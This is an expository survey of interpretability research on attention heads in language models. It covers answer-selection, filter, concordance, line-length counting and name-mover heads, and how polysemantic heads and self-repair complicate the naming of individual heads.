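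To test this, they turned the "correct answer" feature down at option B and up at option A or C, and the model's answer changed accordingly. For each option, they steered every token from the start of its text through the next option's label, which for option B meant "1945" through "(C)". If a head reads the feature at the end of that span, a plot of its weights will show it attending to "(C)" when the model is about to answer "B".

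Before these heads act, the model has already done the hard part of the question, which is working out that 1945 is correct. The "correct answer" feature seemed to arise from features for the end of the war, some on the "1945" token and some in the question. Error terms made it unclear how the information got from the question to the option.

Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, found a similar sequence in two open models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B. They used linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read information from a model's activations. Right after the last of four options, a probe could identify the winning option's position in the list. When they shuffled the letters among the options, the probes could not identify the correct letter until near the end of the prompt, where the model has to write it.

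A probe can find information that the model never uses, so Wong and colleagues also ran a causal test. They found one direction that separated right from wrong options at the line break after each option. They then swapped the texts of two options, so that the right answer was under a different letter. When they restored the original values along that direction at both letters, this closed 75% of the gap in the original letter's output score in Llama and 38% in Qwen. As in Haiku, the answer partly followed the mark, even though the text under the letter was now wrong.

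A head that copies whichever option is marked will copy a wrong answer when the wrong option is marked. Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, studied questions that models answer correctly until the prompt includes a passage arguing for a wrong option. In Llama 3, one head in layer 17 had the largest effect on the switch to the wrong option. They ran the model with the misleading passage but gave this head the attention pattern from a run without the passage. The probability of the correct option rose by 42 percentage points on average, compared with 47 points when they replaced the head's whole output. Most of this head's contribution to the error therefore comes from where it attends.

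One direction in the options' vectors largely determined where the head attended, and increasing it in any option's vector made the model more likely to choose that option. Sun and colleagues found the same mechanism in four families of open models, though only on multiple-choice prompts. Such a head attends to the option with the largest component along this direction. That option is usually correct when nothing in the prompt misleads the model, but describing the head as attending to the correct answer overstates what it does.

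### The same head on other text

Luger and colleagues later used HeadVis to examine one of the answer-selection heads in Haiku on a broad range of text. None of the texts where it attended most strongly were multiple-choice questions. They thought a model was unlikely to devote a whole head to such questions, which are rare in ordinary text.

They found the head active in a sentiment classification task and in a dialogue between two speakers, among other texts. Its OV circuit always copied content from the attended token, much as an induction head does. Its QK circuit matched a feature for content the model had marked as relevant with a feature indicating that the model was about to produce such content. In a multiple-choice question, the relevant content is the correct option. More generally, the head seems to help the model repeat something from the context by identifying what the model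 is about to mention.

The answer-selection head could have one behaviour or many separate ones with a similar form. The features differ from case to case, and the multiple-choice feature on the query side never occurs with the sentiment feature on the key side. Luger and colleagues first tried principal component analysis, which plots activations along the few directions in which they vary most. This gave separate clusters for another head in Haiku that has several unrelated behaviours, but the answer-selection head's queries, keys and outputs each formed one continuous cloud. This is weak evidence for a single behaviour, because behaviours can overlap in such a plot and still be separable in other directions.

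In a second test, Luger and colleagues passed the "correct answer" feature through the head's weight matrix that produces keys and checked which other features ended up pointing the same way. The closest ones also represented relevant content, in a wider range of texts. These features are nearly at right angles to one another in the residual stream, but the head's matrix maps them close together. The same was true on the query side. A query that matches one of these key features will therefore tend to match the others, as one would expect if the head treats them all as the same kind of thing.

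Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the head has a single, broad behaviour, but they are not fully convinced. They checked only a handful of examples, and "relevant content" is vague enough to fit almost anything a head might copy. They don't yet have a precise description of the head that they could test on every text to look for exceptions.

### When the question comes after the list

In the World War II prompt, the question comes before the options, so the model can compare each option with the question as it processes that option. When the question comes last, the causal mask prevents the option tokens from attending to it, so the model has to make the comparison at a later token.

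Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, gave Llama-70B prompts such as a list of objects followed by a request to find the fruit. Some heads in the middle layers attended from the end of the prompt to the item that met the condition. The researchers took one such head's query vector from a prompt about fruit and inserted it into a prompt that asked for a vehicle in a different list. The head then attended to the fruit in the new list, so its query evidently encodes the condition "is a fruit" separately from the objects in the first list.

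Replacing one head's query often did not change the answer, partly because other heads compensated. So Sen Sharma and colleagues searched for the set of heads whose queries together had the largest effect, and found 79, less than 2% of the model's heads. Replacing the queries of all 79 made the model favour the item that met the transplanted condition in 86% of cases. The same heads did nearly as well on a person's profession (84%), but worse on the country of a landmark (58%) and a person's nationality (50%), and they failed on rhymes (4%). The heads seem to filter by meaning, and the model must find rhyming words in some other way.

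Removing the 79 heads lowered accuracy on the original task from 100% to 22.5%, while removing 79 random heads left it at 99.6%. Sen Sharma and colleagues also identified heads for other tasks that seem to need the same comparison, but removing those heads had much less effect. Accuracy was still 90% at counting the items of a given kind and 99% at saying whether the list contained one.

Two further experiments separated the parts played by queries and keys. In the first, Sen Sharma and colleagues transplanted the fruit query and also swapped the keys of the fruit and an unrelated item. The model then chose the unrelated item in 78% of cases, so the keys carry the information about what each item is. In the second, they added the queries for two conditions. Because a dot product is linear in the query,

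(q_fruit + q_vehicle) · k = q_fruit · k + q_vehicle · k

A fruit scores well on the first term and a vehicle on the second, so the sum should work as "fruit or vehicle", and it did in 65% of cases. This "or" is only approximate, because an item that met both conditions would score higher than one that met a single condition.

When the question came before the list, replacing the queries had almost no effect. Sen Sharma and colleagues suspected that the model was marking each matching item as it read the list. To test this, they replaced each item's vectors with vectors from runs with other questions, chosen so that exactly one item had been a match in its own run. They also replaced the early-layer vectors at the end of the prompt with vectors from a different question. The model consistently chose the item that had been a match in its own run, even though it answered neither the original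 question nor the new one. When the question came after the list, replacing the items' vectors in this way had little influence.

A model can therefore attend to the right item in at least two ways, and the order of the prompt affects which one dominates. The head may compare a condition with the meaning of each item, or it may find a marker that earlier layers added, as in the multiple-choice prompt. The attention weights may look much the same in both cases.

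### Finding the directions that a head compares

Sen Sharma and colleagues showed that a query holds a condition, but they did not show which part of the query holds it. QK attribution can identify that part if someone has already trained a dictionary of features for the model. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs neither a dictionary nor training. It requires examples where a query and a key match on some property, and examples where they do not match but are otherwise as similar as possible.

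For each query q, the method takes a key k₊ that matches on the property and a key k₋ that doesn't. It multiplies every entry of the query by every entry of the key, which gives a matrix, and averages over many examples:

ΔC = average of q k₊ᵀ − average of q k₋ᵀ

Anything common to the two conditions cancels. As an invented example, suppose queries and keys have two entries. The first is 1 for fruit and −1 for animals, and the second is 1 or −1 at random and has nothing to do with the category. The matching key has the same first entry as the query, the other key has the opposite one, and the two keys share their second entry. The product of the first entries is then always 1 for the matching key and −1 for the other, a difference of 2. The remaining differences average out to zero:

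| | First entry of key | Second entry of key |
|---|---|---|
| First entry of query | 2 | 0 |
| Second entry of query | 0 | 0 |

In a real head, a property does not correspond so neatly to one entry. Singular value decomposition, a standard technique, splits ΔC into pairs of directions, one for queries and one for keys, and gives each pair a size. The rank is the number of pairs with a substantial size, which is how many dimensions the head uses to compare the property.

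Lee and colleagues first tested the method on single heads that they had trained to match items on two hidden properties, so they already knew the correct ranks. The method recovered these ranks as long as the head had enough dimensions for both properties. When the head had too few, it represented the properties in overlapping directions, and the method no longer recovered the correct ranks.

They then applied it to filter heads in Llama 3.1 8B. The categories fruit, animals, vehicles, drinks and countries each had rank 1. In the space spanned by these five directions, the queries for a category aligned with the keys of its members. Swapping this part of the keys between two items, such as a fruit and an animal, moved much of the attention from one to the other, far more than swapping five random dimensions did. Some of the attention did not move, so the heads also respond to something outside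 these five directions.

A second set of heads tracked which object was in which box. The prompts placed nine objects in nine boxes, with statements such as "the jam is in box Z", and then asked which box held one of the objects. Earlier work had suggested that a model can find the box by the object's position in the list (the second box, because jam was the second object) or by the word "jam" itself. Lee and colleagues found both kinds of information in the same heads. Position usually took up two or three dimensions, and the object's identity nine or ten. Swapping either one moved some of the attention to another box, and swapping both moved most of it.

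Because the score is linear in the query, it could also be divided into a part due to order, a part due to identity and a remainder. In one example, the order part raised the score of one wrong box and the identity part raised the score of another. Such errors are easy to miss in the attention weights because softmax can make them very small. A noticeable part of the scores remained unexplained. The method also finds only the properties that someone thought to build examples for, whereas QK attribution can find an unexpected one if the dictionary contains it.

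### Heads that check whether two things fit

Kamath and colleagues studied the second behaviour in Haiku with the prompt "Answer with yes or no. The color of a banana is yellow?" The model said yes, and when they changed "yellow" to "red", it said no. They had expected the model to work out the colour of a banana first and then compare it with the stated colour, but they did not find clear evidence that it did.

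Tracing back from "yes" led to a feature for plausible properties of things, and tracing back from "no" led to a feature for discordant statements. Both features got most of their input from the token "banana", but the features active there did not explain why the model judged one prompt plausible and the other discordant. The prompts differed in which heads carried the information. Kamath and colleagues called the two groups concordance heads and discordance heads.

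In both groups, the query comes from the colour and the key from "banana", but the same pairs of features affect their scores in opposite ways.

| Pair of features | Score in concordance heads | Score in discordance heads |
|---|---|---|
| yellow and banana | rises | falls |
| red and banana | falls | rises |

When a concordance head attends to "banana", its OV circuit turns information from that token into the "plausible property" feature. A discordance head turns similar information into the "discordant statement" feature. In both cases, the attention pattern shows a link from the colour to "banana". The answer depends on which heads make this link, so averaging the weights over heads could hide the difference.

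Kamath and colleagues tested this on the "yellow" prompt. They turned down one "yellow" feature and turned up one "red" feature, only in the queries of these heads. The concordance heads then attended less to "banana" and the discordance heads attended more, and at moderate strengths the answer changed from yes to no. Scaling the output of even one head of either kind was enough to flip the answer, and scaling several together had a stronger effect.

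Changing "no" to "yes" through the concordance heads took stronger steering than changing "yes" to "no" through the discordance heads. Kamath and colleagues suggest that several concordance heads may each check a different aspect of a statement, and that all of them must find a match before the model accepts it, while one clear conflict would be enough to reject it. People can similarly reject 24 × 4 = 1,023,331 without doing the multiplication, because the result is far too large. This explanation is plausible, but the model's confidence in "no" might also have been higher than its confidence in "yes" before steering, which would make "no" harder to overturn.

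The same heads responded to sums. Haiku answered yes to "18+5=23?" and no to "18+6=23?". The concordance heads attended more from "23" to the second number when the sum was correct, and the discordance heads attended more when it was wrong. The important query-side features represented numbers separated by an interval of 5. These features raised the concordance heads' scores when the second number was 5 and lowered them when it was 6.

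The model seems to have detected that 18 and 23 are five apart and checked that difference against the 5. Here too, there was no clear sign that it first computed 23 or 24 and compared the result with the stated answer. It still did some arithmetic, closer to subtraction than to addition, but this gave a property that the second number should have without producing the correct total.

The eigenvalues of W_Qᵀ W_K, the matrix that determines the scores, support this account without depending on features. They are mostly positive in the concordance heads and mostly negative in the discordance heads. Positive eigenvalues are a sign of matching, as in induction heads, while negative ones favour vectors that point in opposite directions. The evidence that the model does not compute the right answer separately is weaker, because a computation hidden in the error terms would have gone unnoticed.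 Kamath and colleagues call their conclusion preliminary and do not know how many kinds of property these heads can check.

*The Validation Gap* (Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) gives more direct evidence that checking and computing can be separate. The study tested four open models from 2024 with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. Each prompt contained a worked solution, such as "5 + 8 = 13. Thus, Jane has 13 apples", and the models had to judge whether it was valid. In the lower and middle layers, the researchers found consistency heads, which attended strongly between matching digits in the result of the calculation and the final answer. If the two numbers were 13 and 16, such a head attended strongly between the two 1s but not between the 3 and the 6. Other heads attended between digits that differed.

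This kind of check can't detect an error that appears in both places. Bertolazzi and colleagues gave the models solutions such as "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples", each paired with a correct solution. Qwen-2.5-1.5B judged both solutions in a pair correctly only 12% of the time, compared with about 60% when just one of the two numbers was wrong. Replacing the activations of six consistency heads with their activations from a prompt containing a detectable error was enough to control the model's verdict.

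All four models could do the arithmetic, completing the sums correctly every time. But probes could read the correct total only in the higher layers, after the middle layers had already done the check. When Bertolazzi and colleagues copied the vector at the result from layer 22 of Qwen-2.5-1.5B and added it at layer 1, accuracy on the doubly wrong solutions rose by about 81 percentage points. The model could evidently use the total in its verdict if it had it early enough.

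The heads in Haiku do something less superficial than those in the small models. Matching digits would not be enough to reject the false statement "18+6=23", because no number appears in it twice.

### The city that does not belong

The head behind the third behaviour, also in Haiku's middle layers, attends mostly between places, with some people and sports teams. Luger and colleagues could tell little else from its attention patterns until they noticed that it attended from "Knicks" to "Kidd" but not from "Nets" to "Kidd", although the basketball player Jason Kidd is most famous as a Net. This suggested that the head avoids attending between things that belong together, so they wrote sentences to test the idea. From "Madrid", it attended to Messi instead of Modrić, who played for Real Madrid. From "Europe", it attended to Zambia, the only country in the list outside Europe.

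For a systematic test, they generated 185 sentences, each of which named five cities and said that all were in one country, when one was not. In 98% of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to the other four. If the head's attention did not depend on where the cities were, this would happen about 20% of the time.

They also compared the head's queries and keys on separate, simpler prompts. They computed a query for each country from "The country X" and a key for each city from "The city X is well known", then subtracted the average query from each query and the average key from each key. A cosine of 1 means that two vectors point the same way, and −1 means that they point in opposite directions. The average cosine was −0.47 between a country's query and the keys of its own cities, and +0.01 between its query and the keys of cities elsewhere. In the residual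 stream, before the head's matrices act, a country and its own cities had an average cosine of +0.17, so the head reverses their similarity.

Luger and colleagues call this same-set suppression. The query gives foreign cities a score close to zero, and softmax turns that into a high weight because the other cities' scores are negative. If the four cities that belong each have a score of −3 and the foreign city has a score of 0, the foreign city gets 0.83 of the weight among the five, and each of the others gets 0.04. QK attribution leaves out this kind of competition between tokens.

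The rule is much harder to see in ordinary text. Some of the texts on which the head attends strongly are not about places, and others mention only places from one region, so they contain no mismatch. Luger and colleagues think they have isolated part of what the head does with places, and that this part cannot be cleanly separated from the rest.

The same head also attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in a text about a trip to Zambia, partly because an earlier head had written Zambia features at "a". The pair of features that contributed most to this attention was Ivory Coast on the query side and Zambia on the key side. The attention had looked meaningless until Luger and colleagues found the earlier head, which they did by ranking all the heads by how strongly they attended from "a" to the charity's name, the only earlier word related to Zambia.

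Luger and colleagues also used the text to test the rule. When they replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08, and with "Lusaka", the Zambian capital, it fell to 0.10. This is consistent with same-set suppression, although here the country is the item that doesn't fit, whereas in the list sentences the country attends to such an item.

Here the mismatched pair of features also raised the score, whereas the cosines suggest that the head is neutral towards foreign places. Both could be true if the head generally tends to attend between places, since subtracting the averages would have removed this tendency from the cosines.

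Luger and colleagues also tried the 51 other African countries. Most got much more attention than "Zambia", which got 0.08, but the median was only 0.27. Suppression may explain why "Zambia" got less than about 0.27, but not why "Ivory Coast" got 0.87. Something else about that name or its place in the text must have mattered at least as much.

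## A head that measures line length

Emails, source code and scanned books often have lines of limited width, and a language model that continues such a text has to predict where each line ends. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. In one prompt, lines are at most 50 characters long, and the last line so far is "element with atomic number 13, also called", which has 42. Adding a space and the next word, "aluminum", would bring the line to 51 characters, so Haiku predicts a line break. If the atomic number is changed to 50, the next word is "tin", which fits, so Haiku writes it.

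To judge whether the next word fits on a line, Haiku needs three quantities: the number of characters since the last line break, the width of the earlier lines, and the length of the word. It has to work these out because its tokens come without their lengths in characters and the prompt never states the maximum width. The filter heads and concordance heads of the previous section respond to properties that a thing either has or lacks, such as being a fruit. A count can take many values, and the way Haiku's heads handle it is hard to state as a rule.

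### A count stored on a curve

Gurnee and colleagues removed the line breaks from ordinary prose and wrapped it again at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, Haiku predicted the breaks in the right places with high probability at every width.

They then looked for features that track the number of characters since the last line break and found ten, each active over its own range of counts. At the word "called" in the aluminum prompt, for example, the features for counts of about 35 to 55 and about 45 to 65 were both active. The ranges overlap and get wider as the count rises.

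The overlap suggested that the features were parts of a continuous representation. For each count from 1 to 150, Gurnee and colleagues averaged the residual-stream vectors of all tokens with that count. The 150 averages lie along a twisted curve, and the position along it gives the count. Six directions capture 95% of the variation among the averages. Mathematicians call such a curve a one-dimensional manifold.

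A linear probe predicted the count from the vectors with an R² of 0.985, where 1 is perfect, but it would not have revealed this shape. A probe can be this accurate even when the model doesn't store the quantity along a straight line.

Two experiments showed that Haiku uses the curve. In the first, removing the curve's main directions from one early layer made predictions much worse where the next token was a line break and had little effect elsewhere. In the second, at the end of the aluminum prompt, the researchers subtracted the average vector for 42 characters and added the average vector for another count. Making this swap only within the six directions was enough to change whether Haiku broke the line.

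The early count is approximate. Probes for the exact number were typically off by 5 characters after layer 1. Later layers make the count more precise.

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) describes a partial replication in open models. Gemma-2-9B predicted 77.9% of line breaks correctly and Pythia-410m 63.8%. The largest GPT-2 has more parameters than Pythia-410m but predicted only 19.7%, and T-Tech suspects that training data matters more than size. In most of the models, the average vectors again formed an orderly curve, and three directions captured most of it, though the curve was clearest in somewhat later layers than in Haiku. T-Tech did not test the effect of changing the vectors. It also wrapped every text at 150 characters, so it could not test how a model compares counts with different widths.

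### Rotating one curve against another

Haiku stores the width of a finished line on a second curve, at the line break that ends the line. An attention head that Gurnee and colleagues call a boundary head forms its query from the current count and its key from the width stored at an earlier line break. The head attends strongly to that line break when the current line is almost full.

In the residual stream, the count and width curves are only weakly aligned. Each count best matches the width equal to it, but with a cosine of at most about 0.25. Gurnee and colleagues found that after the boundary head's matrices transform both curves, the best match has a cosine of about 1, and each count best matches a width slightly larger than itself. A random head from the same layer showed almost no such pattern.

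An invented example shows how this can work. Suppose the model stores a count of i as the point at an angle of 2i degrees on a circle, and a width of k as the point at 2k degrees. If the head's matrices lay one circle on top of the other, the dot product of query and key is

cos(2(k − i)°)

This is largest when i equals k, which is too late, because the line is already full. If the matrices also turn the count forward by 16 degrees, the dot product becomes

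cos(2(k − i − 8)°)

and peaks with 8 characters remaining. For a width of 50, the peak is at a count of 42, and for a width of 80 it is at 72. The head needs no separate rule for each width, because only the difference matters.

One slow circle gives a very flat peak. A second circle that turns by 10 degrees per character, with the same offset of 8 characters, makes it sharper:

| Characters remaining | Slow circle | Fast circle | Average |
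|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.72 | −0.77 | −0.02 |
| 15 | 0.97 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.34 | 0.66 |

Rotary position encoding makes scores depend on distance in much the same way, but its designers fixed the rotations, which count tokens, while Haiku learned a representation that counts characters. Haiku's curve is only approximately a set of circles, partly because it is less precise at high counts. Still, when Gurnee and colleagues described it with such circles, they captured at most 10% less of the variation than with the best choice of the same number of directions.

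Storing each quantity as a length along one direction would not work, because the dot product would be proportional to i × k, which has no peak. For a count of 42, it would be three times as large on a 150-character line as on a 50-character line, even though the longer line has 108 characters left rather than 8. Telling 150 counts apart along one direction would also require some very long vectors, whereas points on a curve can all have similar lengths.

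Because six dimensions must represent many counts, nearby counts have similar vectors, more distant counts have opposing ones, and counts even further apart have slightly similar ones again. The head's scores therefore have small extra bumps at the wrong distances. Gurnee and colleagues note that softmax reduces their effect.

### Why one head is not enough

In the table above, the head has the same score with 15 characters remaining as with 1, so its attention pattern can't distinguish a line with room for a long word from one that is almost full. A second head that peaks at 13 characters remaining can distinguish them, because with the same two circles its averages would be 0.97 at 15 characters remaining and 0.21 at 1.

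Haiku has several boundary heads with different offsets, usually in sets of about three per layer. One of them produced similar outputs with 5 and 17 characters remaining. Its output changed most between 0 and 10 characters and between 15 and 20, while a second head's changed most between 10 and 20, and a third's between 5 and 15. The sum of the three outputs distinguishes all these distances.

As the line of text filled up, each head's output moved almost along a straight line, while the sum of the outputs followed a curve in two dimensions. The nearly straight paths fit the way a head forms averages. If a head divides its weight between a line break and tokens that contribute almost nothing, its output is roughly a fixed vector multiplied by the weight on the line break, so changing the weight only makes that vector longer or shorter. Several heads that write in different directions and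 peak at different distances from the line break can together trace a curve.

Gurnee and colleagues repeated their two experiments on this estimate of the remaining space. As before, removing it mainly harmed the prediction of line breaks. Replacing it with the average for another distance changed how likely Haiku was to break the line after "called".

Whether to break the line also depends on the length of the next word, which the boundary heads don't use. Late in the model, Haiku represents that length and the remaining space in directions nearly at right angles to each other, so a plane can separate the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. On real text, a plane fitted to average vectors gave a true line break a higher value than another position about 91% of the time. Some of the errors arise because Haiku may predict a different word from the one that follows.

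### How the count is built up

Other heads must produce the count before a boundary head can use it. Gurnee and colleagues found producing the count to be the most complicated part. Five heads in the first layer predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads across the first two layers raise this to 0.97. Attention contributes about four times as much to the count as the feed-forward layers do.

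These heads use the last line break as an attention sink. One of them puts its weight there for about the first four tokens of a line, then spreads it over roughly the previous four to eight tokens. Tokens average about four characters, so while the head attends to the line break, its OV circuit writes a count of around 16 characters. Once the line break is too far back for the head to attend to, the line must have at least eight to twelve tokens, and the head writes a much higher count. It also adjusts the estimate if the tokens it attends to are longer or shorter than average. Other heads switch at different points, so the sum of their outputs can track the count along the whole line.

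The first-token sinks described earlier mostly let a head add almost nothing. In this head, however, the amount of attention on the sink roughly measures how long the current line is so far, and the head writes that measurement to its output. Removing all sinks from a plot as noise would also remove this measurement.

Haiku seems to compute the width of finished lines in a similar way, using partly different heads. Gurnee and colleagues did not work out how the model combines the widths of several earlier lines. It might take the largest width or give more weight to recent lines.

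### Whether the head compares two numbers

"The head compares the current count with the line width" is a fair summary of what a boundary head does. The two quantities are its inputs, its score depends mainly on their difference, and the description holds over a wide range of widths. The rule "attend to the line break when the line is nearly full" would be wrong in some cases, because a head that peaks at 8 characters remaining attends less when 1 remains, even though the line is fuller. The rule also turns a gradual response into a yes-or-no condition, which leaves out the differences in strength that let several heads estimate the distance.

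The geometric description led to a correct prediction. After finding one boundary head, Gurnee and colleagues predicted that there had to be others, because one head could not produce a curved output. The summary, that the head compares two numbers, gives no reason to expect more than one head.

A long list of feature pairs, each with a strength, would also approximate the head's scores. For one boundary head, the top pair found by QK attribution was a query feature for a current count of 35–50 and a key feature for a previous line of 40–60 characters. A single rotation can replace the whole list, so Gurnee and colleagues regard the list as true but needlessly complicated, and call the extra complication a "complexity tax". The interpretability company Goodfire has similarly found that sparse autoencoders break curves up into many redundant features, which researchers then have to regroup.

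The features were still needed to find the curve. Gurnee and colleagues first tried probes and patching without them but made little progress, partly because they were looking for quantities that Haiku does not represent separately. Their geometric method also requires knowing what quantity varies along the curve, which is easy for a character count but much harder for an abstract concept. The method may suit other numerical tasks, since Goodfire reported in May 2026 that Llama 3.1 8B has a general-purpose mechanism for addition that works on circular representations of numbers.

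"Compares two quantities" therefore describes the result of the computation but not how the head achieves it. That description may be enough to explain why Haiku broke a line, but not to predict what one head will do at a particular distance or what would happen if that head were missing.

### Git diffs, years and split words

Gurnee and colleagues also looked at what the counting heads do outside wrapped text. They found that some attend to the characters "@@" in git diffs, which list the changes between two versions of a file. In a diff, "@@" marks a place where it can make sense to start counting.

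They then inserted "@@" into the aluminum prompt without changing the length of the line. Heads that normally attend from one line break to the previous one now also attended to "@@", and Haiku no longer reliably predicted the line break. They tried 180 two-character strings in all. Most only moderately reduced the probability of a line break, which was originally 0.79. A few had a large effect, and most of those were strings common in code, such as "}}" and "||". Strings that drew more attention from the counting heads tended to disrupt the prediction more.

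Luger and colleagues later used HeadVis to examine one of the heads that compute the width of finished lines. This is not a boundary head, since it attends from a line break to an earlier line break. On a broad range of text, it had two more behaviours:

| Behaviour | Query token | Key token |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring a finished line | line break | previous line break |
| Joining a split year, such as 1776 | "776" | "1" |
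| Joining a split word, such as "interpretability" | "ability" | "interpret" |

Luger and colleagues could assign most of the examples they saw to one of these three behaviours. To check whether the head's activations also separated them, they took the pairs of tokens for which it wrote the largest outputs and applied principal component analysis to its queries, keys and outputs. The three behaviours formed distinct clusters in all three plots. These clusters match the division they had already made from the tokens alone, so they are fairly confident that the head is polysemantic, meaning it has several unrelated behaviours. The plots alone would be weak evidence, because the directions with the most variation need not be the ones that affect the score.

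Even the description of a single behaviour turned out to be partly wrong. Haiku's tokenizer splits every year from 1000 to 1999 into "1" and a three-digit ending. For individual years, QK attribution matched a feature for the token "1" with a feature for the ending, which suggested that the head would link the two tokens in all thousand years. When Luger and colleagues tried the years one at a time in the same prompt, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986.

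They do not explain the cutoff, and it may differ in other prompts. The exceptions, 1987 to 1999, are only 13 of the 1,000 years, but ordinary text probably mentions them far more often than most years of the Middle Ages. Neither the attention patterns nor the attributions had revealed the limit. Each attribution covers only one score, so it can be correct for 1776 without showing that 1990 is an exception.

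Someone who studied this head only on wrapped prose could call it a line-width head, find that every test on such prose supported the label, and still be wrong about most of its uses. They could also misread an experiment that removed the whole head to measure its role in line breaking. Removing it would disrupt the model's handling of years and long words too, which could explain any worse predictions on ordinary text. Changing only the width features in the head's queries and keys would be a cleaner test.

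### Several jobs without superposition

A single neuron in a feed-forward layer can also respond to unrelated things, but it has only one way to report them. Its output is a number times a fixed vector:

neuron output = a · w

If the neuron is active for both cats and cars, it adds the same vector w in either case, scaled by its activation. This is a case of superposition, because later layers can distinguish cats from cars only by using other neurons as well.

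A head that puts nearly all its weight on token j writes

head output ≈ W_O W_V xⱼ

which can point in many directions, depending on what the vector xⱼ contains. With values of 64 numbers, as in the original transformer, the outputs can span up to 64 dimensions. The line-width head could write the first half of a word in some of these, the "1" of a year in others and the line width in others again. A later layer that reads only the line-width directions would receive that information without needing a second head to say which behaviour was active.

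The three behaviours also seldom have to share one query token's attention, because each is mostly triggered by a different kind of token: a three-digit number, the end of a word or a line break.

This shows that a polysemantic head need not involve superposition, but Luger and colleagues have not determined whether theirs does; other heads might carry part of each behaviour. The researchers do not count the boundary heads as attention superposition because each is interpretable on its own, even though the precise estimate needs several of them.

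The number of output directions that a behaviour needs also seems to vary widely. In preliminary work on an 18-layer model, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, grouped features that travelled through the same heads, and found that group sizes varied smoothly from small to large. They had thought they might instead find many small groups, for behaviours that write one fixed thing, and a few large ones, for behaviours such as copying.

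Polysemantic heads appear to be common. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) inspected the ten features most closely tied to each of the 144 heads in GPT-2 Small, and estimated that at least 90% of the heads had several unrelated roles. That figure depends on human judgement of which roles are unrelated. Haiku's answer-selection head, for example, could count as having one broad behaviour or many narrow ones.

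*Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) reports a count that needs less judgement, sorting attention by where the key token is, for example one token back, 17 to 64 tokens back, or just after an earlier copy of the current token. Excluding sinks, the median head's largest category accounted for less than a quarter of its attention. But a head with a single behaviour can also score low on this measure. For example, a head that always attends to the correct option in a multiple-choice question would do so at many different distances.

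Luger and colleagues propose a stricter test for the line-width head, which is to build three separate heads, each with one of the behaviours, and check whether their outputs add up to the original head's output. Nobody has yet reported running this test, so the evidence for three behaviours comes from the clusters and the examples that people have looked at.

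## Previous-token attention shared among several heads

The line-width head has several behaviours, but a single behaviour can also be spread over several heads. Bushnaq and colleagues found that most heads in the second layer of a small language model attend to recent tokens, largely because of a single pair of small pieces of the layer's weight matrices. Researchers have more often analysed heads individually and named each one, a practice that owes much to a 2022 study of GPT-2 small.

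### A circuit of named heads

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small finishes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct answer is "Mary", the name that has appeared only once. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the correct name a higher raw output score than the other name 99.3% of the time, and the average difference was 3.56.

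Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. For each of the model's 144 heads, they replaced the head's direct contribution to the output with its contribution on a sentence about three unrelated people, and measured how far the right name's lead fell. Three heads in the later layers mattered most, and they called these name movers. The name movers attended to "Mary" with an average weight of 0.59, and their OV circuits copied almost any name they were given.

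Name movers attend to "Mary" rather than "John" because four earlier heads attend to the second "John" and write information into the final position that lowers the name movers' attention scores for "John". Those four heads depend on others that detect the repeated name, including two induction heads. An induction head normally helps the model repeat what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, but here its output mainly carries the position of the first "John" to later heads.

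The full circuit has 26 heads in seven groups, two of which were unexpected. One of these groups contains two heads that attended to names as name movers do but lowered the probability of the name they attended to. An attention plot cannot distinguish these heads from name movers, because the difference is in the OV circuit.

When Wang and colleagues disabled all three name movers at once, the right name's lead surprisingly fell by only 5%. Other heads had taken over, and the researchers named the eight most influential ones backup name movers. Only four of the eight had behaved much like name movers before the ablation. Of the other four, one had mostly attended to the first "John" and copied it.

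The 26 heads kept 87% of the lead when the researchers replaced everything outside the circuit with average activations. But a smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads scored about as well, so a high score doesn't show that a circuit is complete. For a harder test, Wang and colleagues removed the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model, and checked whether the two still performed alike. The two performed alike when random sets of heads were removed, but a search for the worst set found a gap of 3.09, nearly as large as the original lead.

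Wang and colleagues used the circuit to predict a way to mislead the model. If the model finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, repeating "Mary" as well should cause errors. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model gave "John" a higher probability than "Mary" 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the extra sentence was about John.

### What later work changed

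The heads that made the right answer less likely have a more general function. The label "negative name mover" accurately described what one of them, head 10.7, did on one kind of sentence. *Copy Suppression* (2023) describes what the head does across the whole range of training text. If earlier layers already predict a word that has appeared in the text, the head attends to that word and makes it less likely, which keeps the model from giving repeated words too high a probability. This description accounts for 76.9% of the head's effect.

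Copy suppression also explains part of the backup effect. Ablating the heads that predict "Mary" leaves head 10.7 with less to suppress, so its negative contribution shrinks, which offsets some of the loss. This accounted for 39% of the compensation in one narrow task.

Compensation also occurs outside sentences about Mary and John. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers disabled a whole attention layer during factual recall, another attention layer had a larger effect than before. This makes it unclear whether to credit the recall to the layer that normally contributes to it or to the layers that would compensate for its loss.

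In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) measured how much the rest of a model compensates when a single head is ablated on ordinary text. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the output score of the correct next token, but replacing its output with one from unrelated text lowers that score by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up 0.3. They found such compensation in several families of models, mostly for heads in later layers. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the correct token's score rose after the ablation.

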